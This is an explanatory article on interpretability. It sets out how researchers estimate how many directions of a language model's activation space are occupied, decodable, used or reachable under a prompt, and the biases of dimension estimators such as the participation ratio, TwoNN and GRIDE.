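# Measuring how much of a language model's representation space is active under different prompts

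## What it means for part of a model's representation space to be active

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, represents text internally as long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such models, treat each list as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. They look for directions in that space that correspond to properties of the text, such as its language, its sentiment or whether it mentions a dog. They also have several tools to study how much of the space is active under a given prompt. These tools measure different things, because "active" can refer to at least five properties, and some can be present without the others.

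### From a prompt to activations

A model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. A stack of layers then transforms this list, and the model multiplies the final result by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*, and its length is the model's *width*. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 1,920 activations before the first word of an answer appears.

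In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list of numbers rather than replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's stream to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes one token at a time using simple units called neurons. Both parts take weighted sums of the numbers in the stream, use them to compute a result, and add that result back. Whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it, so the stream works as a shared memory. Its width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

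Researchers study directions in the stream rather than its individual numbers. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the model would behave identically. So there is little reason to expect a single number, such as the 812th, to have a meaning of its own.

### Directions and superposition

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model as adjusting sliders along many directions at once for each input. If one direction stands for furriness, an activation's position along it gives how furry the thing is. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write an activation as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is how strongly that feature is present. In a standard example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus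 "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues expect features to be directions because most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature that lies along a direction with one such sum, while other formats would take several steps.

This is a hypothesis, and its strongest form, that every feature is a direction, is false. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: some models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. They argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature mattered a great deal in one of their examples, a study by Nanda and colleagues of a model trained on records of the board game Othello.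 Simple linear classifiers applied to the model's activations could tell white stones from black ones only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

A space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. In *superposition*, a model stores more than *n* features by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a small network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest when all five were usually present, but stored extra features at overlapping angles when each was rarely present. The overlap causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours. If few features occur together, the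 interference stays small and a later nonlinear step can filter out much of it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. For example, according to the blog post *how much superposition is there*, 10 trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions interfere with each other less than 100,000 do in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2, as measured by each direction's largest overlap with any other. Width limits the number of features present at the same time more tightly. If later layers read features by weighted sums, doubling that number roughly quadruples the width needed. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng also showed that the direction along which a network writes a feature can differ from the best direction for reading it.

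Some researchers now doubt that superposition explains why some neurons respond to unrelated things, which is what it was introduced to explain. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the classic examples had other causes. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Those findings concern neurons, but the residual stream has less room. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to it. Even if every neuron had a single function, their outputs would have to overlap in the stream unless most were near-duplicates.

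### Five senses of "active"

A single activation is one point and has no spread, so a "context" here means a set of inputs with something in common, such as the same instruction followed by a different question each time.

A direction is *occupied* if activations vary along it over a given set of prompts. Dimension estimators, such as the participation ratio, estimate the number of occupied directions from the spread of the activations. Information is *decodable* if a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on activations, can recover it. A direction is *coded* if a chosen dictionary of directions gives it a non-zero value. Today the dictionary usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list.

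Researchers can establish all of that from recorded activations, but testing for the other two senses requires them to intervene in the model while it runs. A direction is *used* in a given context if removing it from the activations (ablation) changes the output. It is *reachable* if adding a vector along it (steering) would change the output, whether or not the activations already had a component in that direction.

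In real models, information can be decodable from the activations without being used for a particular output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a finding by Konrad and colleagues about a pretrained model that makes moral judgments. A linear probe can read the moral framing of a case from the model's activations, but the framing lies almost at right angles to the direction that drives the verdicts and has no measurable effect on them.

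### An example in four dimensions

A model of width four might, under some prompt, have only activations of the form (±1, ±1, 3, 0), where the two signs vary independently from input to input. Suppose its output depends on each of coordinates 1, 3 and 4 separately and ignores coordinate 2.

| Sense of "active" | Coordinates | Count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupied | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Decodable | 1, 2 | 2 |
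| Coded (the dictionary is the four axes) | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Used, if removal means setting to zero | 1, 3 | 2 |
| Used, if removal means replacing by the average | 1 | 1 |
| Reachable | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |

Coordinate 3 is the hardest case because it equals 3 on every input. It is non-zero, but it has no spread, so a probe can't use it to tell inputs apart. Setting it to zero changes the output, while replacing it with its average changes nothing, because its average is also 3. Both procedures are legitimate. Zeroing tests whether the output depends on the coordinate at all, and averaging tests whether the output depends on how the coordinate varies across these particular inputs. A model could well represent a standing instruction such as "answer in French" in the same way, with a value that is constant throughout the context and essential to the output.

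The counts can also change without any change to the model. If coordinate 3 equals 0 under a second prompt, pooling the activations from both prompts makes that coordinate occupied and decodable. Changing the dictionary can have an effect even if the prompt stays the same. For example, replacing the first two axes with the two diagonals between them turns the pair (1, 1) into (√2, 0) and the pair (1, −1) into (0, √2). Each activation then has two non-zero entries instead of three, while the occupied count stays at two.

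In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call coordinate 2 "causally disconnected" because it varies with the input but does not affect anything downstream. They call coordinate 4 "dormant" because it could change the output but does not differ between inputs. They warn that an experiment that mixes the two can mislead. Suppose a researcher picks the diagonal between coordinates 2 and 4 and copies one input's position along it into another input, a procedure called patching. If coordinate 2 is +1 in the source and −1 in the target, the patch moves the target's coordinate 2 from −1 to 0 and its coordinate 4 from 0 to 1. The output changes only because the patch activated coordinate 4, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model had been carrying the sign of coordinate 2 along that diagonal. Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in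 real models, in a task about identifying names and in the recall of facts.

### The choice of denominator

To express the number of occupied directions as a fraction of the space, we need a total to divide by. The obvious choice is width, the number of dimensions in the space. Width is a true upper limit on occupied directions, since points in four dimensions cannot spread along more than four independent directions, but it is a poor total for features. In the earlier example of five features in two dimensions, if only two of the features occur in some context, in varying amounts, they already spread the activations over the whole plane. The model is then using 100% of its space measured by width, but only 40% measured by features.

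Dividing the number of active entries by the size of an SAE's dictionary is meant to give the share of features that are active, but the researcher chooses that size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on the same models. They point out that nobody knows the true number of features and that the training data affect what a dictionary contains. If 50 entries were non-zero on a token, that would be 1.2% of a dictionary with 4,096 entries and 0.04% of one with 131,072. Under the paper's theory, larger dictionaries add progressively rarer features. Most of these would be inactive in any one context, so the share should keep falling as dictionaries grow.

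One can also compare the directions occupied under one prompt with those occupied over a large and varied collection of prompts. In the four-dimensional example, if other prompts vary coordinate 3 but none vary coordinate 4, the fraction is two out of three. The numerator and denominator then both count occupied directions, and directions that no text occupies are left out. The result depends on the collection, and no collection contains every prompt. This is probably the best of these options for comparing prompts within one model, as long as the collection stays fixed.

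A model has a fixed number of neurons, so the share in use is well defined, but the share can mislead on its own. A larger model may use a smaller share of its neurons and still use more of them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in error within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed about 14,000 neurons, or 37.9% of its total, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 21.5%.

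Share of variance, another common measure, can be a very poor guide to which parts of a representation a model uses, as it was in one task tested on Claude models. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments that split the vector for a concept into two parts. One part combines a few directions tied to words the model could say, and it holds a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then swapped in a different one by changing either part of the vector by the same amount. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they changed the word-linked part, but in only 5% when they changed the other part, which holds the remaining 93% or so of the variance.

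Activations can occupy every dimension and still leave most of the space empty. If only a few features are present at a time, each activation lies on a flat sheet spanned by those features' directions. With eight features in three dimensions and two present at once, there are 28 possible pairs, so every activation falls on one of at most 28 planes through the origin. Together the planes span all three dimensions, so a dimension count gives three, but planes have no volume, and a point chosen at random would miss them all. The word-linked directions in Claude have the same geometry on a larger scale. There are more of them than the stream has dimensions, so weighted sums of them could in principle produce any activation. But the researchers found only about 25 meaningfully active at a time, and combinations that sparse account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. If features in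 general are this sparse, the midpoint between two activations will usually be one that no prompt produces.

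## How occupied dimensions are counted, and whether the count is sound

Researchers count the directions that activations occupy under a prompt by running the model on many inputs that share the prompt and recording one activation from each, at the same layer and usually at the last token. Some estimators use how the variance of these activations is divided among straight directions, and others use the distances between neighbouring activations. Both kinds have known biases, and two papers from August 2026 show that a count can change, or a comparison between counts can reverse, without any change to the model.

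### Counting straight directions

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, λ₁, λ₂, λ₃, …. If they are 4, 1 and 1, with no variance in any other direction, the exact number of occupied directions, called the rank, is 3. In real activations, almost every direction has at least a little variance, so the rank mostly reflects the model's width or the number of inputs. Researchers therefore prefer less strict counts. Del Giudice (2020) describes the general idea as finding how many dimensions at right angles with equal variance would be equivalent to the data.

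The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

For variances of 4, 1 and 1, the participation ratio is (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18, or 2. If *D* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly *D*. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a tiny variance in a new direction barely changes the ratio but raises the rank by one.

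Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli introduced in *The Effective Rank* (2007), uses entropy instead. Divide each variance by the total to get shares p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and compute

exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …)

The variance shares here are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which give an effective rank of about 2.4. The original definition uses singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations rather than variances. Here they are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, which gives 2.8. A reported effective rank is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies the version.

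A third measure is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. The largest component accounts for 67% and the top two for 83%, so the count is 3. An 80% threshold would give 2. Recanatesi, Bradde and colleagues (2020), in *A scale-dependent measure of system dimensionality*, object that such thresholds are arbitrary and prefer the participation ratio.

The three measures diverge more when variance has a long tail. If the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the participation ratio is 2.5, the effective rank is about 5.1 and the 90% count is 6, although infinitely many directions are occupied. The participation ratio gives the most weight to the largest variances, which is a drawback if small variances matter, as they did in the Claude experiment on word-linked directions.

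### Counting coordinates on a curved surface

Points on a circle spread over two straight directions, but one number, the angle, is enough to locate each of them. Intrinsic dimension (ID) is meant to count how many such numbers are needed, so it would be 1 for the circle. Most ID estimators use only distances between close neighbours, because a small enough patch of a smooth curved surface is nearly flat.

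The simplest estimator of intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, it computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the points near a given point are scattered evenly over a *d*-dimensional surface, so that a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to rᵈ. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that it lies within half that ball's radius is (1/2)ᵈ. In general, the chance that μ exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ. The method's main attraction is that this probability doesn't depend on the density of the points.

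To estimate *d*, Facco and colleagues plot −log(1 − F) against log μ, where μ is a point's ratio and F is the fraction of points whose ratio is no larger than μ. They fit a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the estimate. They leave out the largest 10% of ratios because a few outliers can tilt the line badly. On 2,500 points from a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the method gave 2.01.

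The same formula shows why neighbours at nearly equal distances produce a high ID. Half of the ratios should exceed 2^(1/d), so the median ratio is 2 in one dimension, 1.41 in two, 1.07 in ten and 1.007 in a hundred. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In a hundred dimensions, 63% lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. The nearest neighbour therefore tends to be almost as far away as the second nearest.

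Levina and Bickel's maximum likelihood estimator uses *k* neighbours instead of two. With Tᵢ for the distance to the *i*-th neighbour, the estimate at one point is

[ (ln(Tₖ/T₁) + ln(Tₖ/T₂) + … + ln(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)) / (k − 1) ]⁻¹

If a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimated dimension is about 1. If they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 13. Researchers usually combine the estimates by averaging their inverses over all points, then inverting the average.

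GRIDE, the estimator most common in recent work on language models, compares two neighbours that are further out. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derived how the ratio of any two neighbour distances should be distributed. In the usual version, μ is the distance to the *k*-th neighbour divided by the distance to the (k/2)-th, and its probability density is proportional to

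d (μᵈ − 1)^(k/2 − 1) / μ^((k − 1)d + 1)

Setting *k* = 2 gives TwoNN. For larger *k*, no formula gives the *d* that makes the observed ratios most likely, so a computer searches for it.

Noise is the reason to include more distant neighbours. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral curve in three dimensions, so the true ID was 1, and added a little random noise. TwoNN returned 2.99 because the noise dominated at the very short distances it uses. A larger *k* can reduce the effect of noise, but only if the surface is evenly filled and roughly flat over the larger neighbourhood.

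Facco and colleagues found a similar effect with a flat plane and faint noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was the correct 2, but it rose as they added points, because neighbouring points were then closer together and the noise had more effect on the distances between them. An ID estimate therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. The usual remedy is to try several scales and use one where the estimate is stable, as *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) does.

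### Errors from a limited sample

Even a well-defined measure can be badly off when there are too few inputs. Chun and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the ordinary participation ratio follows

1/estimate ≈ 1/inputs + 1/neurons + 1/true value

The neurons term is needed because brain recordings capture only some of the neurons. Researchers can record every number in a language model's activation, so this term drops out. If the true value is 100, the estimate is then about 50 from 100 inputs and about 91 from 1,000. Two prompts with identical geometry could appear to differ by almost a factor of two because one was measured on more inputs.

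The bias arises because the calculation averages products of activations from several inputs, and some of those products include the same input more than once. Chun and colleagues leave those products out. They tested the corrected version on a Llama 3 model, using the last token of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, though it still rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected estimate hardly depended on the number of sentences.

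Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each point is a token's average activation over a limited number of contexts, so some random error remains in every direction. That error makes the variances look more equal than they are and moves the participation ratio towards the full width. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the measure from the covariance between them, since errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other.

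Nearest-neighbour estimators need a number of points that grows exponentially with the dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) tested TwoNN and the maximum likelihood estimator on 5,000 points drawn from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew quickly as the true dimension increased. Researchers often respond by treating estimates of intrinsic dimension as lower bounds and comparing only their pattern across layers. That is reasonable if the bias is about the same at every layer, but Schulte and Rügamer argue that it varies between layers.

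### Do ID estimates track the true dimension?

Many studies have found that estimated ID rises in a network's early layers and falls in later ones, and some have interpreted the rise as the point where the model forms abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer also found the rise when they ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and applied GRIDE to the last token, but they argue that the true dimension cannot be rising.

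A map is *Lipschitz* if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor L. Weighted sums, the usual activation functions, normalisation and the addition of a layer's output to the residual stream all have this property, and so does any chain of these steps. The dimension of a cloud at a point is *d* if the share of the cloud within radius r of that point shrinks like rᵈ as r goes to zero. A Lipschitz layer sends everything within r of a point to within Lr of that point's image, so the share of the new cloud within Lr is at least the share of the old cloud within r. The constant L doesn't affect the exponent in the limit, so a layer can lower the dimension, for example by squashing a sheet into a line, but can't raise it.

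The standard form of attention is not Lipschitz over all possible inputs, but it is over any bounded region, and Schulte and Rügamer say their theorem holds within such a region. A more serious gap, which they do not discuss, is that the theorem applies to everything that enters a layer, which in a transformer means the activations of all the tokens together. Studies of language models usually measure only the last token, and attention keeps adding information from the other tokens to it. If every prompt ends in the same word, for example, the last token's embedding is the same point for all of them, but its activations differ between prompts after one layer of attention. The last token's own dimension could therefore rise without contradicting the theorem. The argument is more convincing for the convolutional image networks they also tested, where the measured activations are the whole input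 to the next layer.

Their other argument closes this gap for language models. A vocabulary is finite, so all prompts of finite length can be numbered in one infinite list. Each prompt produces one activation per token at each layer, so the activations can be listed too. A set of points that can be listed has dimension zero under the standard definitions. This holds at every layer, however the model processes the tokens, so no positive estimate can be the true dimension in the strict sense.

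That is correct, but a true value of zero for every model and every prompt can't be used to compare them. Facco and colleagues had already addressed a similar problem in molecular simulations. Given unlimited data, the exact dimension of a simulated molecule's motion is three times the number of atoms, but the molecule hardly moves in most of those directions. They argued that the useful number is how many directions vary appreciably at the scale of interest. An ID estimate for a language model could still describe the shape of the cloud at some scale, even though it isn't a literal count of coordinates.

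Schulte and Rügamer looked for what drives the estimates and found that, in early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which pushes their ratios towards 1. For example, if two distances of 1.0 and 1.2 both grow by 4, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.04. If those were the median ratios, TwoNN's estimate would rise from about 4 to about 18. The width cannot explain the change in the estimates, since it is 4,096 at every layer of these models. The average angle between activations from different prompts also barely changes. Activations get longer with depth, but that alone would not be enough to change the estimates, because multiplying every distance by the same factor leaves their ratios unchanged.

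The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which is the logarithm of the kind of effective rank that gave 2.4 earlier, matched estimated ID most closely. The two rose and fell across the layers in much the same way in all three language models and in several image networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that ID estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance spreads over straight directions. Similar curves do not establish a cause, but the explanation is plausible because an even spread makes neighbour distances more similar. If it is right, the eigenvalue measures provide much of the same information and are easier to interpret.

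### The effect of vocabulary

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) estimates the intrinsic dimension (ID) of Qwen3-8B's final-token activations for 10,000 passages ending in a noun and 10,000 ending in a preposition. Nouns had the higher ID at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 passages per word, prepositions had the higher ID. The first result may therefore reflect the greater variety of nouns in the sample rather than richer meanings.

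To find out why, they built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, with every passage ending in a noun. The number of distinct final nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000 across the datasets, and the text before the noun always varied. They estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) with GRIDE at six scales, from k = 16 to k = 512.

This happens because activations for the same word tend to cluster, even when the contexts differ. With N passages and n distinct nouns, each noun has N/n passages. If *k* is smaller than N/n, a point's *k* nearest neighbours can all end in the same noun, and the estimate measures how one word's activations vary with context. If *k* is larger, some of the neighbours must end in other nouns, and the estimate starts to reflect how different words are arranged. The change begins when the number of distinct nouns reaches N/*k*.

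For k = 128 and 10,000 passages, the 128th neighbour must end in a different noun once there are about 78 nouns. GRIDE compares the 128th neighbour with the 64th, so the change is complete only when the 64th must also end in a different noun, at about 156 nouns. These two thresholds divide the eleven datasets as follows.

| Distinct nouns | Passages per noun | What GRIDE compares at k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
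| 1, 25, 50 | 10,000, 400, 200 | Both neighbours can end in the same noun as the point |
| 100 | 100 | The 64th neighbour can, the 128th cannot |
| 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 | 40, 20, 10, 8, 4, 2, 1 | Neither neighbour can |

Below the change, adding nouns lowered the estimated ID, while above it, adding nouns raised the estimate until it levelled off. The rule has no adjustable numbers, and it predicted the change correctly at every scale. It also held for the maximum likelihood estimator, for seven other models with up to 12 billion parameters, and for a mixture of nouns, verbs and other words.

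The rule also explains the reversal. In the original comparison, each preposition had about 230 passages on average and each noun had about four. So at k = 128, the estimate for prepositions mostly measured variation within a word, while the estimate for nouns measured differences between words. With 400 passages per word, both estimates measure variation within a word. The matched comparison is fairer, but it shows only that prepositions are higher-dimensional in their within-word variation, not that they are higher-dimensional in general.

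The clustering weakens towards the end of the network. For each point, Osman and colleagues took as many nearest neighbours as there were other passages ending in the same noun, and measured what fraction of those neighbours ended in that noun. The fraction was close to 1 in early and middle layers, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers in the most varied datasets. One result was an extra late peak in estimated ID for datasets near the changeover, such as the one with 100 nouns at k = 128. A researcher who didn't know about the rule could easily mistake that peak for a sign of a stage in the model's processing. But a peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the changeover, so it is probably a real property of the models.

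Osman and colleagues did not test the participation ratio, but vocabulary should affect it too. Differences between words add variance along directions that a single repeated word would not occupy.

### Rotating the model's coordinates

A matched rotation of a model's residual stream and weights changes the arbitrary axes in which its numbers are stored but not its behavior, so a measurement meant to describe the model should be the same before and after. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, found that a common way of choosing how many components to keep fails this test.

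The method, a form of *parallel analysis*, is meant to separate real structure from chance. It shuffles each coordinate's values independently across tokens, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then recomputes the eigenvalues. After many repetitions, it keeps the leading components whose real eigenvalues exceed nearly all of the shuffled ones. The method is flawed because shuffling preserves each coordinate's variance, which depends on the choice of axes.

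Suppose activations vary along only one direction. If that direction lies exactly along an axis, shuffling the values of that coordinate only reorders the points, so the real eigenvalue never exceeds the shuffled one and the count is 0. If the space is rotated so that the direction lies diagonally between two axes, shuffling removes the correlation between the two coordinates. Given enough points, the largest shuffled eigenvalue then drops to about half the real one, and the count is 1.

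Karasan tested five small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on passages from three question-answering datasets. After each rotation, the models chose the same output tokens on a set of check prompts. The cleanest test used four of the models and only subtracted the average from the activations before counting. Rotation changed the component count in 1,141 of 1,200 contexts, even though the eigenvalues of the unshuffled activations stayed the same apart from rounding error. Random variation in the shuffling is a poor explanation, because a separate run of the full procedure with a new shuffle and no rotation changed only 74 of 1,200 counts.

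In the full procedure, which also rescales each coordinate, the typical count was 39 and the median change under rotation was 2. The procedure uses the count to help decide whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question, and rotation still reversed 26% of those decisions in the median comparison.

The participation ratio, effective rank and 90% count all pass the test because they depend only on the eigenvalues. A rotation changes the directions along which the cloud varies but not the variance along each one, so the eigenvalues stay at 4, 1 and 1. TwoNN, the maximum likelihood estimator and GRIDE also pass because they depend only on the distances between points, which a rotation does not change.

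A measure can lose this protection if a researcher first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step in statistics. If the variances along the axes are 4, 1 and 1, dividing makes all three equal and the participation ratio becomes 3. If the cloud is first rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of the first two axes, the same procedure gives 2.4. Even without this step, the measure is protected only against rotations. In some networks, multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged but changes the neuron's variance, so a participation ratio computed over neurons would change too.

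### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To test whether activations occupy more dimensions under "Answer formally" than under "Answer casually", it is best to start by pairing each instruction with the same list of questions. Both prompts then have the same sample size, and the questions contribute the same words and variety of topics. If one condition has more usable inputs, the researcher should discard some of them at random until the numbers match, or use a corrected estimator such as the one from Chun and colleagues.

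Token position affects the estimate because it determines which tokens are compared. In many chat formats, every prompt ends with the same marker, so a nearest-neighbour estimate at the last token describes how that one token's activations vary with context, whatever the value of *k*. If the last word of each question is measured instead, the estimate depends on how many different words there are and how often each one repeats. Either position is reasonable, but a comparison between two prompts must use the same position and layer for both.

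Some studies pool the activations from every token, so longer inputs contribute more points. Points from the same prompt are not independent. Schulte and Rügamer cite a finding that tokens within one prompt grow more alike through the layers of a Llama model. Fifty prompts of 200 tokens are therefore much less informative than 10,000 separate prompts. Length can also matter when activations are taken from a single position, because a longer instruction gives attention more text to draw on and moves the question further from the start. The two instructions should have the same number of tokens where possible. If they can't, a neutral instruction as long as the longer one would show how much of the difference is due to length.

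Comparing prompts with a nearest-neighbour estimator requires the same sample size, repetitions per word and *k*. Matching *k* alone is not enough, because the 128th neighbour is much closer in a set of 10,000 points than in a set of 500, and the number of points that share a word affects whether that neighbour comes from the same word or a different one. The result should also hold over a range of scales. Data preparation should match too, including whether the researcher subtracts each prompt's average separately. Repeating the measurement on different random subsets of the questions shows how much the count varies by chance, and a difference between prompts means little unless it is clearly larger than that variation.

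Equal counts don't imply that two prompts occupy the same directions. If activations vary equally along directions 1 and 2 under one prompt, and equally along directions 3 and 4 under the other, both participation ratios are 2. Pooling the two sets of activations, after subtracting each set's own average, would reveal the difference. If both sets have the same total variance, the pooled participation ratio would be 4, but it would be 2 if both prompts occupied the same plane.

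## What dimension estimates show when the prompt changes

Across many kinds of text and prompt, most estimates of the dimension of activations fall between 5 and 40, in models whose activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. It is less clear what raises or lowers an estimate. Shuffling the words of a text can do either, depending on which activations the researcher collects. One study found a link between dimension and how well a model predicts a text, but the link nearly disappears in another study. Experiments on instructions also suggest that a prompt can change a model's answers by shifting or rotating its activations without changing the number of dimensions they occupy.

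### Tokens within one text, or last tokens across many

A cloud of activations can have one point for every token in a single prompt, which shows how the parts of that text differ inside the model. It can also have one point for the last token of each of many prompts, which shows how whole texts differ. A comparison of "Answer formally" with "Answer casually" would normally use the second kind.

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, studied the token clouds of single texts. They used the first 1,024 tokens of 2,244 texts from the Pile, a large public collection of training data. To disrupt a text's meaning without changing its vocabulary, they cut it into 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 blocks and shuffled the blocks. The estimated intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. They tested every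 level of shuffling on one text, and the peak rose as the blocks got smaller. Shuffling all 1,024 tokens individually also raised the average peak, both over all 2,244 texts in Llama 3 8B and over 50 texts in Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

Shuffling had the opposite effect on last tokens. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, through five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. With ordinary text, ID again rose to a peak, which lasted from about layer 7 to layer 20 in four of the models and came later in the fifth. With shuffled text, ID stayed low at every layer. The peak was also missing from untrained models and grew during training. Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage at which a model forms an abstract representation of its input, partly because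 small classifiers first did reasonably well on tests of syntax and meaning around those layers.

The two results are compatible. Viswanathan and colleagues repeated a simplified version of the last-token experiment with Llama on their own texts, and shuffling again lowered the estimate. So the reversal comes from the kind of point cloud measured, not from the choice of models or texts.

One proposed explanation is that the last tokens of shuffled sequences have less meaning in common, but that alone does not explain why the estimate should fall. A more likely reason is that in ordinary text, attention can add many kinds of information to the last token about the phrase it completes. A random string of words provides less of this information, so the activations may differ mainly by which word came last. Within a single text, repetition probably matters more. A coherent text repeats whole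 phrases, and the repeats have very similar activations. This makes many nearest neighbours unusually close, which lowers the estimate. Shuffling keeps every word but breaks up those phrases, so it should reduce this effect.

### Dimension and prediction loss

A model's *prediction loss* on a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Among the 2,244 unshuffled texts, those with a higher loss tended to have a higher ID in all three models, most clearly near the peak. In a fourth model, OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation between loss and ID was 0.69 when ID was estimated with TwoNN and 0.73 when it was estimated at a larger scale. This fits the shuffling result, since shuffled text is much harder to predict and so has a higher loss.

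The link is less reliable for last-token clouds, where each cloud covers a whole collection of texts and collections are compared with each other. Viswanathan and colleagues list correlations of 0.51, 0.13 and −0.46 from earlier work that used different estimators and scales. Only the first is statistically significant.

Dimension and uncertainty should be somewhat related at the last layer, where the model turns each activation into one score per word of its vocabulary. Suppose the scores of D words vary independently between 0 and 1 and the model rules out every other word. The scores then have D dimensions, and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, is about ln D, or 2.3 for 10 words and 4.6 for 100. Real models follow this pattern only loosely. In Llama, the correlation between the logarithm of the scores' dimension and the average entropy was 0.43, so dimension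 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in entropy.

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, argue that intrinsic dimension (ID) and the model's uncertainty about the next word don't have to go together. Reversing the sign of every activation preserves the distances between them, so ID stays the same. But the predictions can go from an even spread over thousands of words to near certainty about one word, if that word's direction in the final matrix is opposite to all the others. This rules out a fixed formula connecting ID to uncertainty, though the two could still tend to rise together in trained models.

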